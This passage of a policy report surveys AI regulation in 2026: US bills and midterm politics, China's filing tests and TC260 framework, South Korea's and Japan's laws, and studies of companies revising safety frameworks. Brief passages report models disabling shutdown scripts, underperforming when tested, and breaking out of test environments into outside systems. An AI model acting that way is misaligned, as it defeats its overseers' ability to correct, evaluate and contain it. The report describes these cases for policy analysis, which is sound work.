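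| Moratorium, 2025 | None | None | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI regulations | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None for developers | Department of Justice, through lawsuits against states | Threat of lawsuits and lost funding | Signed; state frontier laws still stand |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Framework; audits twice a year | Federal attorney general and participating state ones | Three-year freeze on laws about model development | Draft; FRONTIER Act revises its frontier rules |
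| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Framework, yearly audit, continuous assessment of the largest developers | The same attorneys general; Secretary of Commerce for emergency orders | Ban on separate duties concerning transparency, audits and incidents | In committee in September |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care | Federal government, with review by the courts | Override of state AI laws | Unpublished in mid-September |

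### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, and judged strong AI legislation much more likely.

Democrats will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would be four short. The president, who prefers light regulation, could also veto a bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. If all members vote, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. On Hashim's figures, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

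Londono sees this as an opening for a light federal law. But if Congress passes nothing, the state laws remain in force, and many Democrats prefer that to a weak federal replacement. The president needs a bill to pre-empt the state laws, so Democrats can demand substantial duties in return.

Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, have outlined an AI safety law that would keep stronger state laws in place. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the plan on 19 November. The plan is only an outline, so it does not yet create duties for any company or give any official the power to enforce them.

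Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued in December that Democrats cannot wait until the 2028 presidential election to act. But the party has not settled its position on pre-emption. Trahan's bill would override state laws that the Jacobs plan would protect.

Congress can investigate without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight and advises companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. It also recommends reviewing their legal exposure in states with new attorneys general, who may enforce existing laws differently from their predecessors.

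### One national rule or several state rules

Supporters of a national rule argue that AI models cross state borders as soon as a company releases them. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasted its uniform standards with a patchwork of fifty state laws. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that state officials lack. Texas residents cannot vote in California, even if California's law determines what safety information companies publish.

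The patchwork of state laws is small so far, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers already treat the three laws as a de facto national standard. A developer can comply with all three by adopting one framework, reporting incidents within 72 hours and undergoing the audit Illinois requires. That is a modest burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so pre-emption is hard to justify by the present cost of complying.

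The case for uniformity is stronger if more states act. Although the three state laws are similar, other legislatures could choose different thresholds or demand incompatible tests, and New York's office can already add requirements.

Defenders of state laws argue that states can act faster than Congress. California acted while Congress was still debating whether to stop it, and Illinois added an audit requirement that federal lawmakers then proposed in a stronger form. States can also avoid repeating each other's mistakes, but a mistake in a federal law that pre-empts state laws applies everywhere until Congress agrees to fix it.

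But a federal law could be stricter in some respects. The June draft counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if no one is killed or injured. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which California concluded did not meet the state's threshold. The FRONTIER Act's summary also lists loss of control without mentioning injury.

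A federal minimum that left states free to go further would add national expertise and emergency powers while letting states fill gaps that Congress missed. Companies would bear some extra cost if state rules diverged, but Congress could limit this by requiring states to accept a common incident form and audit report. Full pre-emption would be easier to defend if the federal duties were at least as strong as the state ones and lasted at least as long as the ban on state laws.

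## Rules in China, South Korea and Japan

South Korea has a single national law with safety duties for the largest AI models, while the US Congress is still debating one. China has no such law, but a company there needs the regulator's approval before offering a chatbot to the public. Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, contains no penalties. Only South Korea's law has binding duties aimed at systemic risk, and they may not yet apply to any model.

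### China's check before release

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, requires a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers nearly every general chatbot open to the public. A company that builds an app on another company's approved model needs only a simpler local registration. The Measures don't apply to models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without filing anything.

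The company assesses its own service, or hires someone to do it, and files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The filing includes the assessment report, the rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Provincial officials review the filing, try out the service and then pass the case to the CAC's headquarters, which makes the final decision. The CAC had approved several hundred services by the end of 2025.

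The tests come from TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC. Its February 2024 requirements, the basis for a national standard that took effect in 2025, list 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", for example by calling for the overthrow of the state. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A service has to pass three tests of its answers:

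- at least 90% of its answers to 1,000 or more questions about these risks must be acceptable;
- it must refuse at least 95% of 300 or more questions that it should not answer;
- it must refuse no more than 5% of 300 or more questions that it should answer.

A service could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, but would fail if it refused 16 harmless questions in 300. The last test stops companies from passing by refusing to discuss anything political.

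None of these tests measures what a model can do. Kestrel, the invented hacking model, could break into 17 of 40 business networks and still pass if its answers were acceptable. Under the 2024 requirements, providers should be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and should watch for misuse in making malware and biological or chemical weapons, but the requirements set no test or threshold for these risks.

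A provider that discovers illegal content after releasing a model must stop producing it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. AI-generated content has needed labels since September 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* lists four standards for generative AI, of which only the labelling standard is mandatory. Labelling has driven much of this year's enforcement, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes another recent rule that is also about consumer protection.

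Chinese officials can order a provider to suspend its service, so they can keep an unapproved chatbot off the market. This gives them more control over releases than California has, and they use it mainly to regulate content. Fines come from other laws. The highest is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, for serious violations of personal data rules.

### Catastrophic risk in China's safety framework

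TC260 deals with catastrophic risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0 appeared in September 2025. The CAC guided the project, and contributors included Alibaba and Huawei (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The framework covers nearly 30 risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures.

It warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Its countermeasures include keeping sensitive data in these fields out of training, a safeguard the EU's Code also suggests. To address loss of control, it calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. It also warns that criminals could train malicious models from open-weight ones, but the only countermeasure it proposes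 is stronger assessment of how flaws spread from these models.

The framework is not binding, so a company could ignore its advice on circuit breakers without breaking any rule. It also sets no level of risk at which a company should withhold a model.

China may later turn TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework into binding rules. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and a draft plan for the standards to implement it four months later. The labelling standards were in force within a year of the first version. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. But the labelling standards are weak evidence that China will act as quickly on weapons or loss of control, because labels serve the government's long-standing interest in controlling information. Sheehan and Singer identify politically sensitive content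 as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far.

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about loss of control. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework names no company, but the last description closely matches OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

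The new version also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development could go beyond what people can foresee and control. It calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risk and adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

It is still guidance, and companies can't be fined for departing from it. In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law described it as a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot therefore has good reason to take the guidance seriously.

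### Chinese companies' promises and the law in 2026

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but most Chinese developers did not. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open about their practices. A state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, plays a central role in the commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. They carry no penalties and, unlike the Seoul commitments, do not include a promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

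Some companies have gone further with particular models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter for autumn 2026 has headlines about a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and an effort by Moonshot to limit the hacking ability of its Kimi model. A model limited in this way could still be better at hacking than its predecessor, and a signatory of the Code would have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

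Such efforts are not yet typical. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, researchers who attended China's main AI conference in July found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. If so, the content of the binding rules matters a great deal, because companies will mostly work on the risks that officials check.

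In 2026, no binding Chinese law or standard dealt mainly with frontier risk. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January includes a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that it creates no new duties for developers. Legal scholars have drafted comprehensive AI laws, but the government has not adopted them.

More is happening in technical standards. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety this year under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In May, the group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people (Trivium China, *China holds major AI safety standards meeting*, 2026). In July, the authorities also began building a safety benchmark for AI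 models. It addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). Those are ordinary product faults, so the benchmark may add little on catastrophic risk.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Most of the Act concerns consumers and people affected by AI decisions. Companies must tell users about generative AI, and high-impact systems in sensitive fields are subject to additional requirements, such as human oversight. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* identifies separate safety requirements for frontier models, which are the part of the Act that addresses systemic risk. A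 very powerful system used in a sensitive field can be subject to both the high-impact and frontier requirements, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

The safety duties in Article 32 apply to "high-performance" AI, which the decree defines partly by training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, the same number as in the US states. The operator of such a system must:

- identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life;
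- have a system for monitoring safety incidents and responding to them;
- submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act.

These duties resemble a much shorter version of the Code. But the Act itself does not require outside evaluators, forbid the release of a model with unacceptable risks, or list risks that every company must examine. The law firm Shin & Kim describes the Act as applying when a company offers an AI service, so it probably does not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers.

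The safety duties may not cover any existing model. The government believes that no model, Korean or foreign, meets the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. This is surprising if compute is the only criterion, because Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 took more than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP to train. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the threshold as if compute were enough. Asia News Network describes compute as one of several indicators, which fits the government's view better. The extra criteria give the ministry some room to decide which models count, and they let a company argue that the duties don't apply to a model that exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

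The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300, roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum. A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue earns that in 16 seconds. The Act has no criminal penalties for breaking these duties. For the safety duties, the ministry must first order the company to correct the breach and can fine it only if it ignores the order. Asia News Network says all the Act's fines work this way, but Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists failure to give users advance notice as a separate ground for a fine. If that is right, the ministry can more easily fine a company for not telling users that they are dealing with AI than for not assessing whether its model could cause a disaster.

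The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced a grace period of at least one year for these fines, so the ministry will not impose any before 22 January 2027. Shin & Kim add that the grace period also covers investigations and corrective orders. The duties have still applied since January 2026, as the EU AI Act's duties did during its first year without enforcement.

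A grace period for a new law is reasonable if companies can use it to find out what they must do. That had not fully happened by November, when Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, complained that it was still unclear who owes which duties. According to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), Kang also said the Act has too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an autonomous AI system causes an accident. The government's ethics principles, announced in August, do not fill these gaps. According to Lee's *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026), their three core values and seven guidelines are not binding.

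### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's law, by contrast, is meant to promote AI research and wider use of AI. The government relies on existing laws, such as those on copyright, personal data and crime, to deal with most harm. The Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted that December.

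Article 7 of Japan's AI Promotion Act requires businesses that provide or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. Under Article 16, the government collects information about AI, analyses cases in which improper development or use has violated people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice based on what it finds. The government cannot use the Act to force a company to hand over documents, open a model to testers or delay a release. The Act also has no compute threshold and no separate duties for the most capable models.

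In October 2025, users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 were making clips with well-known anime characters. Japan's government asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright, and the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, suggested that the government could use the AI Promotion Act if the company did not act voluntarily. In January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. The minister responsible for AI, Kimi Onoda, left open the possibility of legal measures if the service did not improve.

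It is hard to tell how much these requests achieved. OpenAI had promised copyright holders more control before the government's request, and X was under pressure from several countries, including some that could fine it. Both cases also concerned content, so they provide little evidence of whether a company would follow Japanese advice to delay a profitable model because of a risk that had not yet materialised.

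Supporters of this approach can argue that Japanese companies usually follow official advice even when it is not binding, and that officials can issue it quickly as technology changes. The argument is weaker for systemic risk because most developers of the most capable models are American or Chinese. These developers have less reason to care about their standing with Japanese officials, and Japan would have to rely largely on other governments' rules and tests.

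### Duties and sanctions

| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty before release | Security assessment and filing for public services that can influence opinion | Identify, assess and reduce the risks of high-performance AI | No specific duty |
| Duty after release | Stop and report illegal content; label AI-generated content | Continue managing risks, respond to incidents and submit results to the ministry | Cooperate with government measures |
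| Regulator | Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices | Ministry of Science and ICT | No dedicated regulator; the government investigates and advises |
| Maximum sanction | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | 30 million won, after a grace period of at least one year | None under the Act |
| Rules on systemic risk | Safety framework, not binding | Article 32, binding, but possibly covering no model | None specific to the most capable models |
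| Rules on content or consumer protection | Filing tests, labels and limits on AI companions, all backed by sanctions | Notice to users; duties for high-impact systems | Existing laws, plus advice under the Act |

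## Whether companies do what the standards ask

Outside researchers mostly have to judge companies by the companies' published documents. On that evidence, the leading developers have kept many of their promises, and their safety frameworks cover more risks than they did before legal duties began. But the companies have loosened many earlier commitments, often without telling readers. None of the studies shows that a law has made a model safer.

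### The White House pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights (parameters) and report publicly on what the models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on whether they had kept these promises. They split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

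The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Part of this gap exists because the pledges suited some companies badly. Several signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

The results for individual promises are more useful than the totals:

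- On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit 17%.)
- On rewarding outsiders who report flaws, the average was 34%, and eight companies scored zero.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.
- On marking AI-generated images and sound, the average was 92%, but half the companies made no such content and mostly got the points automatically.

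A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledges. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but they already had a commercial reason to do so.

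### Late and missing documents

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because each company either published a safety framework by February 2025 or did not. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted four companies with a framework in September 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 by December 2025. About 20 companies had signed the commitments, so roughly two in five had not published a framework ten months after the deadline. xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

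Companies have also been late with reports on particular models. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card until about three weeks later. Google called the early release experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

Google's explanation was weak, since a model can do the same harm whether or not its developer calls it experimental. SB 53 now requires transparency reports at deployment, but its definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to evaluate a model, so a company could make a similar argument.

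### Company frameworks and the Code

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025), written before the Code was final, compares the third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, it quotes relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens the complaint that the Code demanded things no developer had considered. It does not show that the companies already complied, which the researchers did not try to judge.

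The December study by Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
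|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The most telling gap is the large one in governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer without any scientific breakthrough. The median score for having a risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described the role in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

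These percentages do not measure compliance with the Code. The researchers work for SaferAI, and their criteria follow a risk management framework that some of them helped to write. They recorded whether a company's framework contained a commitment, not whether the company kept it. A company can also give the AI Office a fuller framework than the one it publishes. The findings are still relevant because the Code requires signatories to have an executive who monitors risk and to set out criteria for acceptable risk. Unless their unpublished frameworks were much better, most of these companies needed to make large improvements to meet the Code.

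Some of the later changes do match the new duties. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code makes every signatory examine, and few companies covered it before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, found that several developers who updated their frameworks in 2025 added sections on manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and models that copy themselves. Google DeepMind has added manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models to its framework. The timing and subjects suggest that the Code had some influence. But companies were also learning more about these dangers from their own tests, so they might have added some of the sections anyway.

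### Signatories and companies that refused

If the Code improves conduct, its signatories should do better than other companies. The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. The overall score is an average on the American university scale, where 4.0 is an A.

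| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter? | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | No | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D |
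| Mistral | Yes | 0.33 | F | No grade |

The five companies that signed the Code average 1.59 on the index, and the four that didn't average 0.89. But the whole difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were already known for their safety work. The other two signatories, xAI and Mistral, average 0.49, and three of the four non-signatories scored higher than both. The comparison is also slightly circular, because signing the Code is one of the index's indicators.

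Even a large gap between signatories and other companies would not show that the Code caused it, because companies choose whether to sign. A careful company has less to change and therefore less reason to refuse. Meta rejected the Code but still improved more than any other company, with a more detailed framework that now covers loss of control. California's law applies to Meta regardless of what it signs, which may explain part of the improvement.

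xAI's result raises a question for the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking xAI's risk thresholds to its decisions about release. The Code requires exactly such a link, and xAI signed that chapter. Mistral's position is harder to judge. The institute urged it to publish a full framework, but the Code mainly requires a signatory with a systemic-risk model to send its framework to the AI Office. Mistral could have done so without the public knowing.

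Of the eight companies with earlier grades, one improved, three stayed the same and four fell. The lower grades do not show that those four companies became less careful in six months, because the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and the experts chose how much weight to give each indicator.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had a lasting replacement, although by July 2026 the Code's duties had applied for almost a year and SB 53 for six months. Neither stops a company from withdrawing a pledge to pause. SB 53 lets companies rewrite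 their frameworks, and the Code requires them to justify their criteria for acceptable risk but not to keep the old ones.

### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Code requires a changelog, which goes to the AI Office. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether companies tell the public what they have changed. Zhu collected 43 versions of frameworks from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven of those developers.

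Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, and then checked whether a reader of the company's own announcement or changelog would have learned of it. The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. The companies did not mention 118 of them. For another 134, they named the commitment or its general type but not what had changed. The share of silent changes is therefore 64% on a strict reading, which counts both groups, and 30% on a lenient reading, which counts only the 118.

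Google DeepMind's earlier safety framework set a threshold for models that accelerate AI research "substantially", and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version dropped the number, while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". In its own earlier framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version contained only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change.

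Of the changes companies made to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. If the 173 entirely new commitments are also counted, just under half of all material changes were weakenings. On the strict reading, companies made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Zhu also compared revisions published before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

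| | Before 2026 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent changes, strict reading | 60% | 67% |
| Weakenings, as a share of changes to existing commitments | 78% | 72% |
| Weakenings, as a share of all material changes | 57% | 41% |
| The same, without Meta | 57% | 52% |

Companies' accounts of their changes were no more complete after the duty to justify changes began. The duty may do little to make accounts more complete, since a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. The figures on weakening are a little more encouraging, because companies added more new commitments after the law began, but most of the improvement comes from Meta, whose 2026 revision contains 57 new commitments.

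Three revisions with an account before the date and five after it are too few to separate the law's effect from chance. The Code's duties also began in August 2025, and New York signed its RAISE Act that December, so a company revising its framework in early 2026 had several reasons to do so. Zhu relied on Claude models for much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, though they agreed much better on whether a commitment had become weaker.

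The clearest sign of legal influence is Anthropic's new Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Its promise to publish and justify changes within 30 days closely follows SB 53. When Anthropic revised the older policy in 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework. The public account of the revision never connected the two documents, so someone who read only the better-known policy would have thought the commitments had disappeared.

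Anthropic was also the only company to publish marked-up versions showing every edit. It did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 material changes. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, because the company knows what it has edited, and it would let a regulator see at once whether a "clarification" had removed a safeguard.

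xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. The last, from December 2025 to June 2026, made 44 material changes, of which 24 were weakenings. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law. But if xAI is a large frontier developer and published no justification within 30 days, it is hard to see how it complied with SB 53. This would be a much simpler case for California's attorney general than a dispute over how to interpret a framework.

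### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute of that kind arose weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

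*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the company's reply. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the framework required these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and used substitute tests.

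The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the framework did not look ambiguous at all.

OpenAI's reading may be what its staff intended when they wrote the framework. But a company that explains an unclear rule only when it releases the model is deciding what the rule means after seeing the test results. If it knew the wording was unclear, it should have corrected the framework first. A court would still have to decide whether the text supports OpenAI's reading, and SB 53 contains no rule for interpreting ambiguous frameworks. The law excuses misleading statements about compliance if they were reasonable and made in good faith. That could protect OpenAI's public claim that it had complied, but it would not excuse a departure from the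 framework.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the Attorney General said only that the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly. By early December the office had announced no SB 53 case over the release.

The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI does not settle the matter. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds like the breach that SB 53 punishes. But the complaint's title page cites other laws, and the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes a case about development and testing, not this release. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also wants a court order to stop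 such risky activities, which SB 53's penalties could not do by themselves.

Even without a penalty, SB 53 affected how OpenAI responded to the complaint. OpenAI had to defend its reading of a particular sentence and state that it was "confident in our compliance", whereas under the Seoul commitments it could have treated the accusation as a public relations problem. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI's framework was specific enough to check.

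### Costs and delayed releases

None of these studies measures what compliance costs, but a rough calculation shows the scale. If the developer of Kestrel, the invented hacking model, had $40 billion in yearly revenue and employed 100 people on the Code and the state laws at $500,000 each, it would spend $50 million a year, or about 0.1% of revenue. The same team would cost 10% of revenue at a company that takes in $500 million, though a smaller company would probably have fewer models to test.

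Delay could cost the large company more than staff do. If another month of work cost it $100 million in sales, as in the earlier example, it would lose twice what it spends on the team in a year. The company can avoid much of this cost by testing while it finishes the product, which the Code encourages through its lighter tests during development. The cost is highest when a test finds a real problem, which is when the rules are meant to delay a release.

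Evidence on model releases in Europe does not isolate the effect of the AI Act. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that the share of releases delayed or withheld is slightly higher in the EU than in the UK. Some European delays, however, have causes in other laws. In July 2024, more than a year before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over using people's posts as training data, which is a matter of privacy law.

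The best-documented case of a government stopping a frontier model comes from the United States, which has no federal law on such models. The Future of Life Institute notes that the June export control order against Anthropic came within days of Fable 5's release. A company that avoids Europe because of the AI Act therefore still risks a sudden halt.
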